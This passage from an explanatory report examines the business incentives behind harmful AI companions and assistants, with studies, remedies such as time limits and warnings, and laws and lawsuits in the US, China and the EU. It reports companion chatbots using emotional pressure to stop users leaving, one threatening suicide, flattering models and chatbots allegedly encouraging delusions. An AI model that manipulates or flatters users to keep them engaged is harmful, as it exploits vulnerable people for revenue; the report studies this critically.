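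Anthropic's June 2025 analysis, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional and found that people tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of them. The company said it couldn't tell whether this reflected any lasting benefit, because it had looked only at what people wrote within single conversations.

### When does preventing harm pay?

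Suppose a companion app earns $10 a month from each user and loses 5% of its users every month. The average user stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and brings in $200. A more flattering version would earn $12 a month, but what it would earn in total depends on how many people leave:

| Version | Monthly revenue per user | Share of users who leave each month | Total revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $10 | 5% | $200 |
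| Flattering, and users tire of it | $12 | 8% | $150 |
| Flattering, and users find it hard to leave | $12 | 4% | $300 |

If users tire of flattery, the company loses money in the long run, so it has a reason to avoid flattering them, much as Google had a reason to show fewer adverts. But the flattering version would stay ahead in total revenue for the first 14 months, so a start-up that needs to impress investors within a year might choose it anyway. If flattery instead makes users dependent, the company gains from the harm even in the long run.

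Customers who foresaw the harm would pay more for a safer product, but naive customers wouldn't. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found evidence of such naivety at American gyms. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went only about four times a month. Each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Many had probably overestimated how often they would go.

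People are more likely to underestimate their future use of a tempting product. In a 2004 paper, DellaVigna and Malmendier showed that a company selling such a product to naive customers profits most by charging more for each use than it costs to provide and making it hard to switch. Competition doesn't solve this problem. Rivals may offer a free month to attract customers, but they have little reason to lower later charges that customers don't expect to pay.

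The source of a company's revenue also matters:

- **Advertising:** Each extra hour of use lets the company show more adverts, so it has a direct reason to keep people talking. Ruan and colleagues note that advertising is now entering AI assistants too.
- **Flat subscriptions:** Heavy use can cost the company money. If a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 50 cents in computing, someone who talks for 60 hours loses it $10. The most profitable customer talks very little but never cancels.
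- **Payment by use:** A company that sells messages earns more from every extra conversation, including an argument.

A company that charges a flat subscription therefore has less reason to maximise hours of use, but just as much reason to make leaving difficult. An assistant that erodes people's skills also gives them more reason to keep paying, as in the earlier example of the engineer.

Competition helps most with harms that customers can detect. An employer can test whether its programmers still find faults in code when the coding assistant is off, and change supplier if they can't. A lonely person choosing between two AI companions can judge only by first impressions and other users' reviews. A company that made its companion less flattering might lose this customer to a rival before any benefit appeared. Legal liability could give the company more reason to prevent the harm by making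 it pay for some of it.

### Companions that don't want users to leave

Some companion apps already respond to a goodbye in ways that keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model chat briefly with their characters and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five apps, the characters used emotional pressure in an average of 37% of replies, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon, acting hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, never used emotional pressure.

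The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 people, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five kinds of pressure kept people longer than the neutral reply. In a sample of people who kept talking, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

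In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made them more curious but no more likely to think that carrying on would be fun, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. An A/B test that measured only time in the app would still have favoured the reply.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one ("I exist solely for you") and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, averaged 43, no higher than the neutral reply, so it seemed to carry the least risk of driving people away.

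These experiments measured only a minute or so of extra use, which does little harm by itself. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined longer relationships through interviews with 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. After her companion's farewell, one woman began to doubt her decision to delete the app. Another said that her companion threatened to kill itself if she left. A third found that arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him.

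Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but their interviews show only what users experienced, not what the companies intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on someone in a book. A chatbot could also pick up jealous or needy behaviour from the fiction in its training data. But companies do sometimes aim for engagement directly. Knox and colleagues, discussing possible causes of harmful behaviour in companions, cite XiaoIce, a popular chatbot that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement.

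## What reduces the harm, and at what cost?

Time limits that people set for themselves can reduce overuse, and AI tutors that give hints can prevent the loss of learning that occurs when pupils copy answers. There is less evidence for the other remedies, especially those for AI companions. New laws on companions mostly require notices and plans for responding to suicidal users, which do little about harm that builds up over months.

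### Warnings and disclosure

People who underestimate a harm may change their behaviour when they learn about it. In a four-week American trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016), 40% of smokers whose packs showed pictures of the damage from smoking tried to quit, compared with 34% of those whose packs had only text warnings.

A warning about AI companions would have to be vaguer, because nobody has shown how a year of use affects the average person. It could accurately state only that long use might make some people lonelier, and a lonely user could easily assume it didn't apply to them.

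Laws on companion chatbots usually require a different notice, one saying that the chatbot isn't human. Most users already know this, and knowing it doesn't seem to change how they respond. In De Freitas's 15-minute experiment, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot felt about as much relief as those who thought it was a person. In Kirk's trial, people became sadder about parting from an AI even though most didn't think AI assistants were conscious. The notice protects anyone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but it doesn't cover what months of use might do to users. Most people need only a moment to read it, though someone who has nobody else to talk to may find it painful.

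### Limits, reminders and taxes

Limits set in advance can help people with present bias, as the time-limit tool in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did. Phones already come with similar tools, but few people use them. Allcott and colleagues blame this partly on companies hiding the tools in settings menus, since most of their participants set a meaningful limit after being guided through it. They suggest governments could require companies to prompt users to set limits, or to turn on default limits that users can change.

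People may abandon a tool if they can't override its limits, but a limit may not restrain them if they can override it immediately. Apple's and Google's built-in limits usually allow an immediate override. Making people wait a few minutes for an override might work better, because they would be deciding about the near future instead of giving in to an immediate temptation.

The app One Sec makes people pause before they open a distracting app. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the distracting app, and by the end they tried to open it 37% less often than in the first week. But they had installed One Sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no control group.

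Reminders to take a break seem much weaker. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared on a gambling site after someone played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Only 0.7% of sessions ended when a simple message appeared, and 1.4% when the message gave more advice.

Compulsory limits can fail too. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. But their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall among children.

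A tax on chatbot use would be hard to set. Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm from a pack of cigarettes, but nobody can yet do the same for an hour with a chatbot. An hourly tax would also cost the most for people who spend many hours with a companion chatbot because they have no other company.

### Hints and practice without AI

The guided tutor's results in the Turkish trial suggest that hints can prevent the loss that comes from copying answers. But hints also slow down the task, and a pupil who wants the answer can open another chatbot. Restrictions can also reduce learning, as the trial with economics students suggested. Hints suit people who are trying to learn, but they would mostly annoy an engineer who has to fix a website within the hour.

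Skilled workers could do some of their work without AI to stay in practice. Research on airline pilots suggests, but doesn't prove, that recent practice keeps a skill fresh. If an AI assistant saves an engineer 10 hours a month, the engineer would give up about one of those hours by doing a tenth of the work alone. That may be a small loss if it protects the skill.

A doctor who turned the AI tool off for one colonoscopy in ten would miss growths in about one extra patient in every 200, going by the 4.9-point gain in the American veterans' hospitals. Simulators avoid this harm to patients, but they may train people only for the failures they rehearse, as the Boeing 747 study suggested.

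Regular practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on randomly chosen days, and if the tool caused the fall in their detection rate, those days didn't prevent it.

### Cooler companions and more human contact

A company that wants its companion to displace fewer friendships could make it less warm. In Kirk's trial, people grew less attached to colder models but also enjoyed them less. They were no less lonely after a month, so there is no evidence yet that a colder companion leads people back to their friends.

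A chatbot could also encourage people to see others. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update to ChatGPT had cut by about 80% the replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. That figure doesn't measure whether users then contacted friends. Encouragement to see others might also make things worse for someone with no friends.

Introducing people to each other looks more promising, because a fellow student did much better than a chatbot in Li's trial. A companion app could match willing users in the same way. But a match would probably help a housebound person less than it helped students who shared a campus.

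### Notice before a companion changes

People who depend on a companion can also suffer when a company changes it. In a study that Boles describes, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play in 2023. The other came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with GPT-5, which users found colder.

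| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing a companion that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The reaction may have been smaller partly because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, but Replika's users also probably had more to lose, since the app is for intimate relationships. The study counted words such as "depressed" and didn't assess anyone's health. People who post on these forums are also probably more attached to their chatbots than most users are.

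In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 occasions on which companies changed or withdrew a companion. Reddit posts showed immediate increases in anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking. Several of these reactions were worse when people lost features that had sustained the relationship, or when the company gave them little help with the transition. However, if users kept their companion in some form, the researchers included the change only when there was a record of users reacting badly, so the results probably exaggerate the distress that a typical change causes.

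Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than those for whom it ended suddenly. The benefit was greater for people who were more attached.

Giving users advance notice has few drawbacks when a company is closing a service or replacing an old model, but it is harder to justify when the old model is dangerous. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, and a month's notice would have exposed users to its flattery for another month.

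Safety measures can cause grief. Replika changed its app after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children, but the change also affected adults outside Italy. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user had led to legal and regulatory pressure. Some of those who lost access were highly distressed.

### What the laws require

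California, New York and China now have laws specifically about AI companions, while the European Union relies on broader rules.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Evidence that it reduces slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Have a plan for suicidal users, disclose AI where people could be misled, and give known minors extra protection | Weak for disclosure, break reminders and compulsory time limits |
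| New York | AI that remembers users, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains personal conversation | Have a plan for suicidal users and tell everyone regularly that they aren't talking to a human | Weak, because most users already know |
| China | Services that imitate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction | Avoid encouraging dependence, let users leave easily and give notice of closure | Some for easy exit and notice |
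| European Union | AI systems in general | Avoid manipulation that causes significant harm, and disclose AI unless it is obvious | Experiments show that manipulation keeps people talking, but not that it causes lasting harm |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but a general assistant like ChatGPT may still count as a companion because many people also use it for company.

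California strengthened these rules in September 2026 with *Senate Bill No. 1119* (California Legislature, 2026). According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a notice at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and another every three hours. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so it is less clear whether it covers ChatGPT. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

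These reminders would miss many heavy users. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends about 700 hours a year with it, but would never get a three-hour reminder.

In both states, the plans for suicidal users require the chatbot to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers to American crisis lines became less intent on dying during the call, though the study had no comparison group. The referral may save lives in an emergency, but it won't help someone who is slowly losing touch with friends.

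China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to addressing slow harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies must not flatter users to the point of making them dependent and damaging their real relationships. They also must not design services to replace social contact or offer minors a virtual partner or family member. The full text, available in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires companies to give all users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

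One rule requires a companion to end the conversation when the user asks to leave. De Freitas's experiments support this rule, since emotional pressure kept people talking after they had tried to say goodbye. Another rule requires notice when a company closes a service, so it may not cover an update that changes a companion's personality.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) that applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. In the earlier example, flattery brought in an extra $2 a month per user, or $200,000 a month for a company with 100,000 users. The power to shut a service down is probably a stronger deterrent.

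The EU's AI Act allows fines for prohibited manipulation, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its preamble notes that harm can accumulate over time. But regulators must show that a system distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that is merely pleasant and always available might not meet that test. In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act that TikTok's design was addictive. That Act's rules for online platforms cover services that spread users' content to the public, so they may not apply to a private chatbot.

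None of these laws focuses on the loss of skills. China excludes work assistants and educational services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to K.G.M., a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Allcott and colleagues describe this as the first trial among thousands of pending lawsuits over social media addiction. The verdict doesn't bind juries in the other cases, but it gives companies a financial reason to worry about the design of their products.

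Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026 was followed in October by suits from the attorneys general of eight other states, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

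These allegations mostly concern things a chatbot wrote, which a court can read in a transcript. Slow harm is harder to prove. In an American civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. Statistics about a group often can't show this for one person.

Facebook's effect on students is an example. Five semesters of access made students about 32% more likely to have a diagnosis of depression. For every 100 who would have had a diagnosis anyway, there were therefore about 132 with Facebook. Without further information, the chance that Facebook made the difference for any one of the 132 is:

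32 / 132 ≈ 24%

Facebook would have harmed 32 of the 132 students, but each student could show only about a 24% chance of being one of them, short of the 50% required. If a court relied on statistics alone, Facebook would have to double students' risk of harm before any of the 132 could win.

Evidence about the individual, such as messages sent at three in the morning or a doctor's notes from before and after they used the chatbot, can change these odds. But a person who drifts away from friends over two years may leave few records, and a company can blame a divorce or an earlier depression. The chatbot may also have changed several times during those years, so it is hard to tell which version caused the harm.

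States can avoid some of this difficulty. A state that sues a company for misleading its customers generally doesn't have to prove that the product harmed each of them. Rules like New York's are even easier to enforce, because the attorney general only has to show that a required notice or plan was missing.

### Paternalism

Critics can object that adults are entitled to decide how to spend their evenings. A widower who can't leave the house may know that his AI companion is a program and that it might make him less sociable, and still prefer it to silence. If officials make the companion colder, he loses something he values and may gain nothing. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", since it can provide security and support. The Chinese government seems to agree in part. Its rules forbid companies to encourage dependence but also promote companionship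 services for the elderly, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports.

The objection is weaker for children. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. But restrictions can also make children worse off. California also passed a law in September 2026 that requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or to keep those users off the platform. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the law, arguing that it defined these features so broadly that it would amount to a ban.

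In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Colin Camerer and colleagues, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, reply that a measure can help people who make mistakes while costing others very little. Suppose a share p of people misjudge what is good for them, and each gains B from the measure. The others each lose C. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the measure is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

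Default time limits that adults can switch off do well on this test. Suppose that the 42% of *Digital Addiction* participants who were content with their phone use each spend a minute turning the limit off, and their time is worth $15 an hour, so each loses 25 cents. The limit is worthwhile if the other 58% gain an average of more than 18 cents each. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People would probably value a limit they hadn't chosen less than that, but $4.20 is more than 20 times the gain needed. The main risk is that the people who most need the limit would switch it off too.

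Making every companion colder does much worse. In Kirk's trial, about one extra person in 20 came to want a warm AI more while liking it less. Suppose all of them were being harmed, which the trial didn't show, and a colder companion would prevent it. For the change to do more good than harm, the one person helped would still have to gain more than 19 times what each of the others lost. That is possible if the harm is severe and the others lose only a little enjoyment, but much less likely if some of them lose their main source of comfort, as the widower might.

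Letting adults choose how warm their companion is would reduce that drawback, but the most attached users would probably choose the warmest setting. Delaying a switch to a warmer setting until the next day could help here too, because people could still have the companion they wanted but would have to choose it in advance.
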